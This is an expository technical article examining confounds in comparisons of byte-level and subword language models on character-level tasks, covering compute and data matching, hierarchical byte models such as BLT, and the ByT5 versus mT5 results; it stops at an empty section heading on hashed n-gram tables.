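# Confounds in comparing byte-level and subword language models on character tasks

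## What the comparison is meant to show

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one unit at a time. Nearly all widely used models are subword models, whose unit is a token. A token is a string of characters, often a whole word or a piece of one, from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. A smaller body of research uses byte-level models, which have no such vocabulary and instead take in and put out bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text.

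Byte-level models tend to be better than subword models at tasks that depend on individual letters, such as spelling a word, counting its r's or swapping two of its letters. The obvious explanation, which may well be right, is that byte-level models receive the letters and subword models do not. But the models that researchers have compared rarely differ only in their input unit. Often one model also has more layers, or was trained with more text, more computation or spelling exercises, and any of these could raise its score. So the accuracy gap alone does not show how much of the difference is due to the input unit.

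### One word in two encodings

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one to four bytes per character. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the word "strawberry" is ten numbers: 115, 116, 114, 97, 119, 98, 101, 114, 114, 121. The letter r is always 114, which appears three times. A byte-level model looks up each number in an embedding table of 256 learned vectors and passes the ten resulting vectors to its layers. To write the word, it makes ten predictions, each a choice among 256 values.

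Most subword models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from the same bytes and shortens the sequence. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, replaces that pair with a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through the string "aaabdaaabac". Replacing "aa" with Z gives "ZabdZabac", replacing "ab" with Y gives "ZYdZYac", and replacing "ZY" with X gives "XdXac". The string shrinks from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary grows from four symbols to seven.

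On real text these merges depend only on frequency. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which the model receives as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Each number selects one row of a much longer embedding table. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that its string has five letters or contains two r's. To count the r's in the word, the model must have learned in training that 496 stands for a string with one r, 675 for a string with none and 15717 for a string with two, and then add these counts. A space in front of a word can also change the split. *Tokens & Embeddings* (leerob) gives the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into three pieces when the word stands alone but keeps whole in a running sentence. In bytes, the space adds one number and leaves the others unchanged.

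The difference also affects what the model has to output. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports that "The capital of Spain is Madrid" is six tokens in GPT-4o. Producing it therefore takes six predictions, each a choice among about 200,000 tokens, compared with thirty predictions in bytes, including spaces. This trade-off works well for ordinary prose but less well when the answer is a made-up string, because the model then has to find tokens whose spellings join to form it.

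A subword model can still infer a good deal about letters from the spelled-out words, typing errors and rhymes in its training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question, so this one word is a weak test of what a model knows about letters.

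### Flat and hierarchical byte models

In the simplest byte-level models, called flat models, every layer processes every byte. The standard example is ByT5. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021, *ByT5*) took an existing subword Transformer (the layered network behind almost all current language models), removed its vocabulary and fed it UTF-8 bytes. They kept other changes to a minimum, with the stated aim of "limiting experimental confounds". *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token in a sample of English web text, using the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model. At that ratio, a flat byte model has to run all its layers almost five times as often as a subword model to process the same text.

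A hierarchical byte model avoids most of that extra computation by grouping bytes into patches. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), a small encoder condenses the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large Transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. A patch is about as long as a token, but it doesn't come from a fixed vocabulary, and the small networks still work on the bytes inside it. Designs differ mainly in where they cut. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025), learns where to cut and settles at 4.5 to 5 bytes per patch, close to what BPE produces. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) cuts after every fourth byte. If "strawberry"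 begins at a cut, it is split into "stra", "wber" and "ry", so the large Transformer runs three times, as often as it would with GPT-4's tokens.

"Byte-level" covers both flat and hierarchical models, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a single treatment. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained both kinds from scratch and found the flat models consistently better at manipulating characters. They point out that hierarchical models do most of their computation on units about the size of a word. A weak result for a hierarchical model may therefore reflect how few of its layers work on letters, and it is poor evidence of how much a flat model benefits from working on them.

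### Character tasks

A character task is a task whose answer depends on the letters in a string. The benchmark that most byte-level work reports is CUTE, which Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, built to find out what models know about the make-up of their tokens. Three of its tasks, with the word that Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, use as their illustration, are:

- Spelling: write out "there" with spaces between the letters. Answer: "t h e r e".
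- Insertion: add a "b" after every "e" in "there". Answer: "thebreb".
- Swapping: exchange "t" and "r" in "there". Answer: "rhete".

For a byte-level model, inserting a "b" after every "e" means copying the input and putting byte 98 after each byte 101. A subword model that receives "there" as one token has to retrieve its spelling, edit it, and then find tokens for "thebreb". CUTE also has tasks on deleting and replacing letters, on whether a word contains a given letter, and on whether two words look alike rather than have similar meanings. Most of its words are common, so each is usually a single token.

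CUTE's most useful feature for causal purposes is that its manipulation tasks come in pairs. In one task, the model must add a "b" after every "e"; in its counterpart, the model does the same with whole words, such as adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue". A model that succeeds with words but fails with letters has understood the instruction, so its difficulty is with the letters. However, this comparison takes place within one model. Edman and colleagues expected character-based models to do well on CUTE but tested none, because they knew of none trained to follow instructions and judged that they lacked the resources to train a truly comparable one.

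EXECUTE extends CUTE's composition and manipulation tasks to eight languages with different scripts. It drops the similarity tasks and adds questions about the components of characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It also shows that tokenizers break most Amharic characters into bytes. This makes Amharic a useful natural case, because an ordinary subword model already handles it much as a byte-level model would.

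*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) is narrower and far larger. It has four kinds of question about 175,000 sampled strings of 4 to 10 characters. Two are about counting (how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are) and two are about position (where a letter first or last occurs, counting from 0, so the first "e" in "cheese" is at index 2). Uzan and Pinter built it partly because earlier studies disagreed on whether tokenization causes failures on character tasks at all. They found that features of the token split were only weakly related to success at counting, while on position questions the models did worse the longer the token containing the letter. These are correlations across words within subword models, so they are only indirect evidence about causation, but they give reason not to expect one answer for all character tasks.

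### Confounds and mediators

When a byte-level model beats a subword model on CUTE, the gap may come partly from confounds, which are differences between the models that affect the score but do not follow from the choice of unit. Spelling exercises in the training data are one example. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) convert a finished subword model into a hierarchical byte model of the same name, using data that includes some CUTE-style exercises. Byte models do not require these exercises, and a subword model could be trained on them too. If only one model gets them, the gap reflects both the use of bytes and the practice.

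A mediator is a difference that the choice of unit produces and that in turn affects the score. Switching from tokens to bytes makes the letters visible, which is the effect people usually have in mind, but it also lengthens the sequence, shrinks the embedding table and changes how much computation each stretch of text receives. A confound should always be removed, but whether to hold a mediator equal depends on what one wants to know, because doing so removes part of the effect of switching to bytes.

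Experiments can separate mediators that normally occur together. Gigant and colleagues added the side effects of tokenization to a flat byte model one at a time: extra embedding parameters, four times as much text per training step, and markers showing where tokens would begin or end. The additional text and the markers helped most. However, they measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, so the experiment does not show which of these effects matters for spelling.

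Whether a difference counts as a confound can depend on the matching rule, meaning the quantity that the experimenters hold equal. If both models train on the same number of units, the byte-level model trains on only about a quarter as much text as the subword model. This shortfall comes partly from the input unit and partly from the decision to count in units, and counting in bytes removes it. Maliyawala and Lisal therefore treat it as a confound, which seems right.

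Sequence length is harder to classify as a confound or a mediator. In a flat model, "strawberry" passes through every layer as ten positions, compared with three in GPT-4's tokens. The bytes cause the extra length, so it is a mediator. But the extra length also means more computation on the same word, which could help with counting or swapping letters even if the units weren't bytes. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer sequence as either a burden or an opportunity to use more computation with the same number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights). Someone choosing an existing flat byte model gets the letters and the computation together and has no reason to separate them, but someone testing whether the letters matter does, since there are other ways to add computation. Wang and colleagues added it to their subword models by running the same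 layers four times, and this closed most of the gap to the byte models in predicting ordinary text. Hierarchical models instead reduce the computation, by taking bytes as input but using a short sequence in the main layers.

### Three questions that call for different controls

Much of the disagreement over whether bytes are better comes from running three questions together:

1. Given the same text to learn from, which model is better?
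2. Given the same amount of training computation, which model is better?
3. Given the same computation per character, does receiving the letters help?

The question about equal text matters most where text is scarce, as in a small language or a specialised field. To control for text, both models are trained on the same number of bytes, from the same documents, repeated the same number of times and preferably in the same order. Maliyawala and Lisal did this with ten billion bytes. The amount of computation may differ, and with a flat byte model it differs a lot. In the CUTE results of Wang and colleagues, flat byte models did better than subword models at every size, with parameter counts matched and text roughly matched, but they also used several times as much computation per word at test time. These results give a good answer to the question about equal text, but they do not settle what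 the letters contributed.

People who pay for the hardware will care more about equal training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary sums and products that a training run performs. Under a fixed FLOP budget, a flat byte model has to be smaller than a subword model or train on less text, so a fair test uses the best size for each. Wang and colleagues fitted these optimal sizes over a range of budgets. The subword models predicted ordinary text better at every budget, whereas the byte models did better at equal parameter counts. Both results are valid for the same two families of models. But losing at equal FLOPs is not evidence that letters are useless, because a byte-level model could gain from the letters and lose more by being small.

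Matching computation per character comes closest to answering the causal question but is the hardest to arrange. One way is to equalize both text and training FLOPs, which also equalizes average computation per byte. Hwang and colleagues matched H-Net to a BPE Transformer on both, and Maliyawala and Lisal's pair came within about 2% on computation. But both byte models are hierarchical, so most of their computation goes into patches and only thin layers at either end work on letters, a difference that doesn't show up in the average. The alternative is to keep the byte model flat and raise the subword model's computation to match, for instance by repeating layers. Even then, "berry" gets more passes but only one position in the sequence, while the flat byte model has five, one for each letter and whatever the network computes about it. Before choosing the control, an experimenter has to decide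 whether those extra positions are part of receiving the letters or just more room to compute, which is partly a matter of definition.

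## Training compute and the amount of text read

A flat byte model runs its layers four or five times as often as a subword model on the same text. An experimenter can therefore match the two models on any two of parameters, text and computation, but the third will then differ by an amount that is easy to calculate.

### The budget identity

Suppose a model reads V bytes of text during training, counting repeats, and each unit it processes covers s bytes on average. The model then processes V/s units. If each unit costs M FLOPs, the whole training run costs

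C = M × V / s

For a flat byte model, s is 1. For a subword model, s depends on the tokenizer and the text. Wang and colleagues measured 4.56 on their training data.

M depends mostly on the number of parameters, N. For each unit, the forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about four more, so M is roughly 6N.

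An example subword model has a backbone of 1 billion parameters (the Transformer layers, without the embedding table and output layer) and reads 100 billion bytes, or about 22 billion tokens at 4.56 bytes per token. Training takes 6 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total. The table compares this model with three flat byte models, each of which matches it on two quantities.

| Model | Matched on | Backbone parameters | Text read | Training FLOPs |
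|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | (reference) | 1 billion | 100 billion bytes | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Flat byte | parameters and text | 1 billion | 100 billion bytes | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Flat byte | parameters and compute | 1 billion | 22 billion bytes | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Flat byte | text and compute | 219 million | 100 billion bytes | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

In each comparison, the byte-level model differs from the subword model by the same factor of 4.56. It either uses more computation, which could explain a win, reads less text, which could explain a loss, or has less capacity. In the last case, a poor score would mean little, but a good one would be impressive.

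The approximation M ≈ 6N omits two sources of compute that matter here. Attention, the operation by which each position takes in information from earlier positions, adds more compute for the byte-level model. Its compute per unit grows with the number of positions in the context, and the same passage has over four times as many positions in bytes as in tokens. The output layer, which computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, adds more for the subword model. It takes almost no compute with 256 entries, but a noticeable amount with 49,152.

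Wang and colleagues' formulas for their models show how much this matters. At about 1 billion parameters, attention and similar operations add 1.3 billion FLOPs per unit to the byte model and 0.4 billion to the subword model, while the output layer adds 0.5 billion to the subword model alone. In total, the byte model uses about 4.8 times as much compute per byte of text, which is fairly close to the simple estimate of 4.56. However, only a quarter of the layers in these models use full attention. By the same count, full attention in every layer would raise the ratio to more than 6.

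Researchers also count compute differently. Wang and colleagues count an input embedding lookup as zero compute, whereas *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a full matrix multiplication. Because the subword vocabulary in that paper has 32,000 entries, this adds far more to the subword model's total than to the byte model's, so an equal-compute comparison favors the byte model slightly more than it would under Wang and colleagues' method.

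### How patching changes the sum

Hierarchical byte models get around the problem by raising the number of bytes per step only in the large Transformer, where most of the cost lies. If the small networks cost M₁ FLOPs per byte, the large Transformer costs M₂ FLOPs per patch and a patch averages p bytes, then

C = V × (M₁ + M₂ / p)

If the large Transformer has 1 billion parameters, the small networks have 50 million in total and a patch averages 4.56 bytes, reading 100 billion bytes takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with 6.0 × 10²⁰ for the flat model. Shrinking the large Transformer to about 770 million parameters or lengthening the patches to about 5.9 bytes would reduce this to the subword model's 1.3 × 10²⁰.

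The drawback, as already mentioned, is that few of the layers work on letters. Pagnoni and colleagues published the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) in December 2024. In its largest version, the Transformer that runs on patches has 6.4 billion parameters, the encoder has 20 million and the decoder has 120 million. With patches of 4.5 bytes, the encoder and decoder, which handle individual bytes, do only about a tenth of the computation.

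BLT was the first byte-level design to match subword models at this scale for equal training FLOPs. Pagnoni and colleagues add up the FLOPs per byte of the encoder, the decoder, the layers that pass information between bytes and patches, and the large Transformer, whose FLOPs are divided by the patch length. Their formula omits the separate 100-million-parameter byte-level model used to divide text into patches. A new patch starts where the entropy of that model's next-byte prediction is above a threshold or has risen sharply. At two FLOPs per weight, running this model would add about 0.2 billion FLOPs per byte to a total of roughly 3 billion, so the omission favours BLT slightly.

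Pagnoni and colleagues also equalized context, the amount of text a model can use at once. If two models each had room for 2,000 patches, one with 8-byte patches could use twice as much text as one with 4-byte patches, and might predict better for that reason alone. They therefore fixed the context at about 8,000 bytes in one set of experiments and 16,000 in another, so models with larger patches had shorter patch sequences.

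Longer patches can also let a model read more text during training. For the same training FLOPs, a BLT that cut at spaces and averaged 6.1 bytes per patch read 6 trillion bytes, while one that cut by uncertainty and averaged 4.5 bytes read 4.5 trillion. The model that read more text scored lower, averaging 58.0% on seven general benchmarks compared with 61.1% for the other. A subword model averaged 60.0%. The two BLTs also chose their cuts differently, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the extra text.

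### Loss at equal parameters and at equal compute

The usual way to compare families of models at equal compute is an IsoFLOP sweep. Researchers train models of several sizes on a fixed compute budget, so each model's size determines how much text it can read. The lowest loss occurs at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest read too little text. Repeating the sweep at several budgets gives the best loss each family can reach at each budget. To compare models that use different units, researchers divide the total loss on a text by its number of bytes, which gives bits per byte (BPB), where lower is better.

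Wang and colleagues fitted their sweep with the formula

L = E + A / M^α + B / V^β

E is the loss that remains however far one scales. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The fitted constants show how byte models can do better at equal parameters and subword models at equal compute, as the previous section mentioned. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the formulas predict 1.07 BPB for the best subword model, which has about 410 million parameters, and 1.12 for the best byte model. They predict 1.01 BPB for a compute-optimal byte model with 410 million parameters, but that model needs about eight times the compute (8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) and almost three times the text (50 billion bytes, compared with 17 billion).

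The byte models were also trained with two techniques that the subword models in the main comparison lacked. The first was token superposition, used for the first 30% of training, in which each position holds the average of four neighbouring bytes and the model predicts the next four together. Each group of four counts as one unit, so the byte models read 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text as they otherwise would have. The second was hash embeddings, which are extra learned vectors for sequences of five to eight bytes.

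Wang and colleagues also fitted the other combinations, which allows a fairer comparison. With plain training for both kinds of model, the formulas give 1.15 BPB for bytes and 1.07 for subwords at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With both additions applied to both kinds, they give 1.12 and 1.06. Subword models have the lower BPB at this budget in both cases, but byte models gain more from the additions.

The recipe matters much more for another of their results, that the best byte models read about 3.2 times as much text per parameter as the best subword models. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the fits for the main comparison give 164 bytes per parameter for the byte model and 42 for the subword model. With plain training for both models, the figures are 52 and 42. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from token superposition and hash embeddings, and little of it from using bytes.

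*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, trained 988 models with the BLT design and 320 subword models, on budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. It estimates training compute as C ≈ 6N × B / T, where N is the number of parameters, B is bytes of text and T is bytes per token. For English, the best ratio was about 60 bytes of text per parameter, almost regardless of the number of bytes per token. The familiar rule of about 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for tokenizers with the usual number of bytes per token.

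If 60 bytes per parameter is the right ratio, the models in the worked example are poor uses of a budget of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The byte model with 1 billion parameters would read only 22 bytes per parameter, and the one with 219 million would read over 450. The best flat byte model would have about 600 million parameters and read 36 billion bytes, while the best subword model would have 1.3 billion parameters and read 78 billion bytes. The handicap of 4.56 is split evenly between parameters and text, so the byte model is about 2.1 times smaller and reads about 2.1 times less. Comparing these two models would be fair to both families as products, but the models would differ in both parameters and text.

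Limisiewicz and colleagues also compared units directly. One of their subword models used single characters, which in English are nearly always single bytes. Its best loss at 10¹⁹ FLOPs was 1.268 BPB, compared with 1.064 for ordinary BPE. The losses were 1.052 and 0.946 at 10²⁰, and 0.903 and 0.848 at 2 × 10²¹, so the gap shrank from 0.204 to 0.055 as the budget grew 200-fold. Shorter BPE tokens also did relatively better as compute increased. At the largest budget, a BPE tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, averaging 3.71 bytes per token, did very slightly better than the full tokenizer, which averages 4.57. Every run used the same learning rate, which may not have suited all units equally, but the trend is consistent.

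Lee and colleagues found the same narrowing with flat byte models of 48 million to 1.2 billion parameters. To reach a loss of 1.0 BPB, a byte model needed 7.9 times as much compute as a BPE model (2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs compared with 2.9 × 10¹⁹), but to reach 0.8 BPB it needed only 2.3 times as much. Extending the trend, they predict that the two will need the same compute at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

The formula that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to their subword models gives a similar estimate. In it, loss depends on the logarithmic distance between the unit length and an optimum that falls as compute grows. Single characters and ordinary BPE tokens give equal loss when the optimum is about 2.1 bytes, which the formula predicts at roughly 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Both estimates extrapolate to more than six times the largest budget tested, so their agreement is encouraging but not proof. The required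 compute isn't unusually large, since an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 15 trillion tokens uses about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the trends hold, flat byte models do worse at equal compute only in small experiments.

One possible reason for the narrowing is that byte models learn where useful units begin. Lee and colleagues used their byte model's uncertainty at each position to predict where BPE tokens start, and scored 0.829 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also trained masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden units in any order instead of writing from left to right. The compute penalty for using bytes was much larger there, at a factor of 34 for a loss of 1.2 BPB. The extra compute that bytes require therefore also depends on the training objective. Scattered bytes are harder to interpret than an unbroken run of them, which would explain the larger penalty.

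Lee and colleagues also tested three models that correspond closely to rows of the worked example. A BPE model with 717 million parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, averaged 46.2% on seven tests of reading and common sense. A byte model with 180 million parameters and about the same training FLOPs averaged 41.7%. A byte model with 717 million parameters, trained on the same text as the smaller byte model, averaged 44.2%, although it used about four times the compute of the BPE model. At the 3.74 bytes per token they report for this tokenizer, both byte models read about a tenth more text than the BPE model.

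Lee and colleagues' byte model lost at equal parameters. At about 1 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' byte model won, averaging 54.3% on 21 groups of question-answering tasks compared with 52.8% for the subword model. The benchmarks, data and architectures all differ, but token superposition and hash embeddings are an obvious possible explanation, since Lee and colleagues used neither. The claim that byte models win at equal parameters therefore applies only to particular recipes.

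### What tokens add besides more text

At equal compute and size, a subword model reads more text than a byte model, and it has other advantages too. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Gigant and colleagues changed a flat byte model with 1.7 billion parameters to test seven possible advantages one at a time. In several tests, they removed the change after 50,000 steps and continued ordinary training to see whether any benefit would last.

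| Property of subword models | Change to the byte model | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| More embedding parameters | Extra input vectors for short byte sequences, about 70 million parameters | Small improvement |
| More text per step | Four neighbouring bytes summed into one position; the model predicts the first byte of the next four | Large improvement, which lasted after ordinary training resumed |
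| Knowing where tokens end | A marker on the last byte of each token | Large improvement with the markers, no benefit without them |
| Knowing where tokens start | A marker on the first byte of each token | Clear improvement, part of which remained without the markers |
| Distances counted in tokens | All bytes of a token share one position number | Some improvement, but little lasting benefit |
| Loss averaged over tokens | The loss divided by the number of tokens instead of bytes | Almost none |
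| Predicting whole tokens | The model predicts the next token from the last byte of the current one | Worse than predicting bytes |

The experiment with more text per step tests V directly. Both models took the same number of steps and used almost the same compute, but one read four times as much text. After the model that had read more returned to single bytes, it soon overtook the unmodified model and stayed ahead, with the two losses falling at the same rate. This is good evidence that the difference in the amount of text read causes part of the gap in loss between byte and subword models.

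The results for markers show that some of the gap has a different source. Where a tokenizer ends a token depends on the text that follows. When a marker shows that a token ends at the current byte, the next byte is more likely to be a space and is therefore easier to predict. Subword models always get this hint, which lowers their loss without making them any better at language, and there is no reason to expect it to help with spelling. Markers at the start of tokens contain no information about later bytes, so their lasting benefit suggests that word-like units also help a model learn.

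The small effect of extra embedding parameters may not hold at other sizes, since Gigant and colleagues saw a larger one in models with 68 million parameters. The test of extra text hid the order of letters within each group from the model, which matters for character tasks. Each position held a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so "form" and "from" were identical. The model read four times as much text this way for 50,000 steps, and its loss still ended up lower, but whether its spelling improved too is unknown.

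### BLT, Llama and sixteen times as much text

Nearly all of this evidence concerns loss or general benchmarks, and neither is a good guide to character tasks. Ordinary text seldom requires a model to spell out a word or swap its letters, so a model could become much better at these tasks with hardly any change in its average loss. In Wang and colleagues' byte model with 1 billion parameters, 57% of the bytes in a text each contribute less than 0.1 bits of loss. Many of these are the later letters of words that are predictable from their first few letters. Two models that tie on BPB may therefore differ on CUTE, and a model that does worse on BPB may not do worse on CUTE.

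Pagnoni and colleagues reported CUTE scores for a pair of models matched on both text and training FLOPs, which makes theirs an unusually useful early comparison. They trained BLT on 4.5 trillion bytes and a subword model, with the architecture and tokenizer of Llama 3, on 1 trillion tokens of the same data, or about 4.4 trillion bytes. They also tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 16 trillion tokens. All three models have about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the overall score and some of the individual task scores, in percent.

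| Task | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | BLT, 4.5 trillion bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE overall | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |
| Spell a word | 1.1 | no score | 99.9 |
| Join spelled-out letters | 30.1 | 3.6 | 99.9 |
| Does the word contain this letter? | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| Replace a letter | 0.4 | 1.2 | 48.7 |
| Delete a letter | 34.6 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| Delete a word | 75.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 |
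| Insert a letter | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Insert a word | 33.5 | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Which word is closer in meaning? | 65.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 |

BLT and the smaller Llama run match in text and training compute, so neither factor can explain BLT's 27-point lead. But the lead varies widely by task. BLT is almost perfect at spelling and far ahead at replacing letters, while the two models are practically level at deleting and inserting letters. If access to letters were all that mattered, we would expect BLT to do better at these edits too.

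The models may also differ in how much computation they use at test time. After training, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered BLT's patching threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, so more bytes counted as uncertain enough to start a new patch. This made patches shorter, so the large Transformer ran more often on the same text. They found that the change improved performance but required more inference steps. A subword model has no equivalent setting, because its tokenizer fixes the number of steps. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the change in connection with the general benchmarks, but the CUTE scores come from the same model. If the lower threshold also applied to CUTE, BLT used more computation per letter than the training budgets suggest.

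The comparison with Llama 3.1 is weak evidence about whether a subword model could learn to spell just by training on more text. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude from it that character-level information is hard for BPE models to learn, because BLT did much better with a sixteenth of the data. They may be right, but Llama 3.1 also did worse than the subword model trained on less text, and it is hard to believe that more text made it worse at spelling. Several of its scores are exactly zero, including the one for choosing which of two words is closer in meaning. That task doesn't depend on spelling, and guessing would get about half the answers right, so a zero suggests that the model answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Pagnoni and colleagues themselves say that BPE models might benefit from more work on the prompts.

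The deletion tasks are more informative because both Llama models clearly produced usable answers to them. With sixteen times as much training text, the score for deleting words rose from 75.5 to 84.5, while the score for deleting letters stayed at 34. This is the result to expect if more text improved the ability to follow the instruction but not the knowledge of letters. But this is only one pair of tasks, and Llama 3.1's training data differed in content as well as amount.

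More training text did improve results on misspelled text. Pagnoni and colleagues added noise such as dropped letters, repeated letters and random capitals to HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The Llama model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 56.9% on the noisy versions, and BLT averaged 64.3%. Llama 3.1, also a subword model but trained on sixteen times as much text, matched BLT's average. It also scored higher than BLT, 18.9% to 13.0%, on a task that involves converting written words to their pronunciation. Both tasks depend partly on letters, so it is risky to assume that the amount of training text doesn't matter for character tasks in general.

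## Parameter counts and training recipes

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many of those parameters they use on a given word. A subword model often has two large vocabulary tables, one for input and one for output. Each token uses only one row of the input table, and the output table is used only in the last step, whereas the backbone runs in full at every position. A byte-level model's tables are tiny, so it can have a much larger backbone than a subword model with the same total parameter count.

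### ByT5 and mT5

Xue and colleagues built ByT5 in 2021 from mT5, Google's multilingual subword model. Both models read the input with an encoder and write the output with a decoder. At each of five sizes, they have the same total number of parameters, but a large share of mT5's parameters are in its vocabulary tables.

| Size | Total parameters (each model) | Share in mT5's tables | mT5 parameters outside the tables | Layer width, mT5 / ByT5 | Encoder + decoder layers, mT5 / ByT5 |
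|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 85% | 44 million | 512 / 1,472 | 8 + 8 / 12 + 4 |
| Base | 582 million | 66% | 200 million | 768 / 1,536 | 12 + 12 / 18 + 6 |
| Large | 1.23 billion | 42% | 710 million | 1,024 / 1,536 | 24 + 24 / 36 + 12 |
| XL | 3.74 billion | 27% | 2.7 billion | 2,048 / 2,560 | 24 + 24 / 36 + 12 |
| XXL | 12.9 billion | 16% | 10.8 billion | 4,096 / 4,672 | 24 + 24 / 36 + 12 |

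ByT5's embedding tables hold at most 0.3% of its weights. Xue and colleagues used the rest for wider layers, and made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder because byte models performed better with a deeper encoder. In *A Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Tokenizer-free Multilingual Pretrained Models*, Sun, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) report that ByT5-Small has 298.5 million parameters outside these tables, almost seven times mT5-Small's 44 million. At the XXL size, the ratio is only about 1.2.

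mT5 had the advantage of training on about four times as much text as ByT5. Both models trained for a million steps, with about a million tokens per step for mT5 and a million bytes for ByT5. Xue and colleagues measured 4.1 bytes per token, so mT5 read about 4.3 trillion bytes and ByT5 about 1 trillion. Sequences were 1,024 tokens or bytes long, so mT5 also had about four times as much context. ByT5 had the advantage in computation, since it needs 1.13 to 1.25 times as many operations per sequence. Each of its sequences covers about a quarter as much text, so it uses about five times as many operations per byte.

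On ordinary language tests, the results vary with the size of the backbone. ByT5 beat mT5 on GLUE, a set of English classification tasks, by 80.5 to 75.6 at the Small size and by a smaller margin at Base, but scored slightly lower at the three larger sizes. Xue and colleagues suspect that the small byte models won because more of their parameters were active on every example, and the scores are consistent with that explanation.

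The pattern differs for tasks that depend on spelling. Xue and colleagues trained both models to convert words typed in Latin letters into South Asian scripts, to turn spellings into pronunciations, and to inflect words, such as changing "eat" to "ate".

| Task | mT5-Small | ByT5-Small | mT5-XXL | ByT5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transliteration, character errors (lower is better) | 20.7% | 9.8% | 16.6% | 9.6% |
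| Pronunciation, words with an error (lower is better) | 54.0% | 14.8% | 40.1% | 13.8% |
| Inflection, correct words (higher is better) | 66.5% | 88.3% | 78.0% | 90.9% |

The most informative comparison is between ByT5-Small and mT5-XXL. The subword model, mT5-XXL, has 36 times as many parameters outside its tables, more layers and four times as much training text. By Xue and colleagues' operation counts, it also uses about four times as much computation per byte of training text. Yet it performs much worse on all three tasks. These differences all favor the subword model, so they can't explain the byte model's lead. The byte model still has more positions per word, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of access to letters from the effect of the extra positions that come with them.

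The CUTE results of Wang and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Their 200-million-parameter byte model scored 99.2%, while a 3-billion-parameter subword model trained on slightly more text scored 80.8%. Both models had also been trained on CUTE-style tasks.

ByT5 also lost less accuracy than mT5 on noisy text. Xue and colleagues corrupted the input of the Large models on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how far each model fell below its own score on clean text. This partly corrects for differences in general ability. With random capitals, mT5 lost 25.7 points and ByT5 lost 1.5, even though both had trained on text with the same noise. When only the test text had random capitals, the losses were 19.2 and 5.9 points. The difference was much smaller when letters were randomly dropped, with mT5 losing 10.2 points and ByT5 8.2 after training on that noise.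 A change of case can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones, whereas deleting a letter removes information from both models' input. These results support an effect of the input unit, but its size depends heavily on the kind of noise.

Xue and colleagues also trained two extra models that make a cleaner pair, an mT5-Large with ByT5's deeper encoder and a ByT5-Large with mT5's narrower layers. Their layers match in width and number, and the difference in total size (1.18 billion parameters compared with 668 million) is almost exactly the size of mT5's vocabulary tables. The byte model scored lower on XNLI (78.3 to 81.5), slightly higher on question answering (87.8 to 87.1) and higher on summarization (12.3 to 10.8), after training on a quarter as much text. So ByT5's performance doesn't depend entirely on its wider layers. But the deeper encoder also helped mT5, and on question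 answering it cut the standard ByT5-Large's lead over mT5-Large from 2.4 points to 0.6. This pair would have been the best one for testing spelling, but none of these three tasks tests it.

### Hashed n-gram tables

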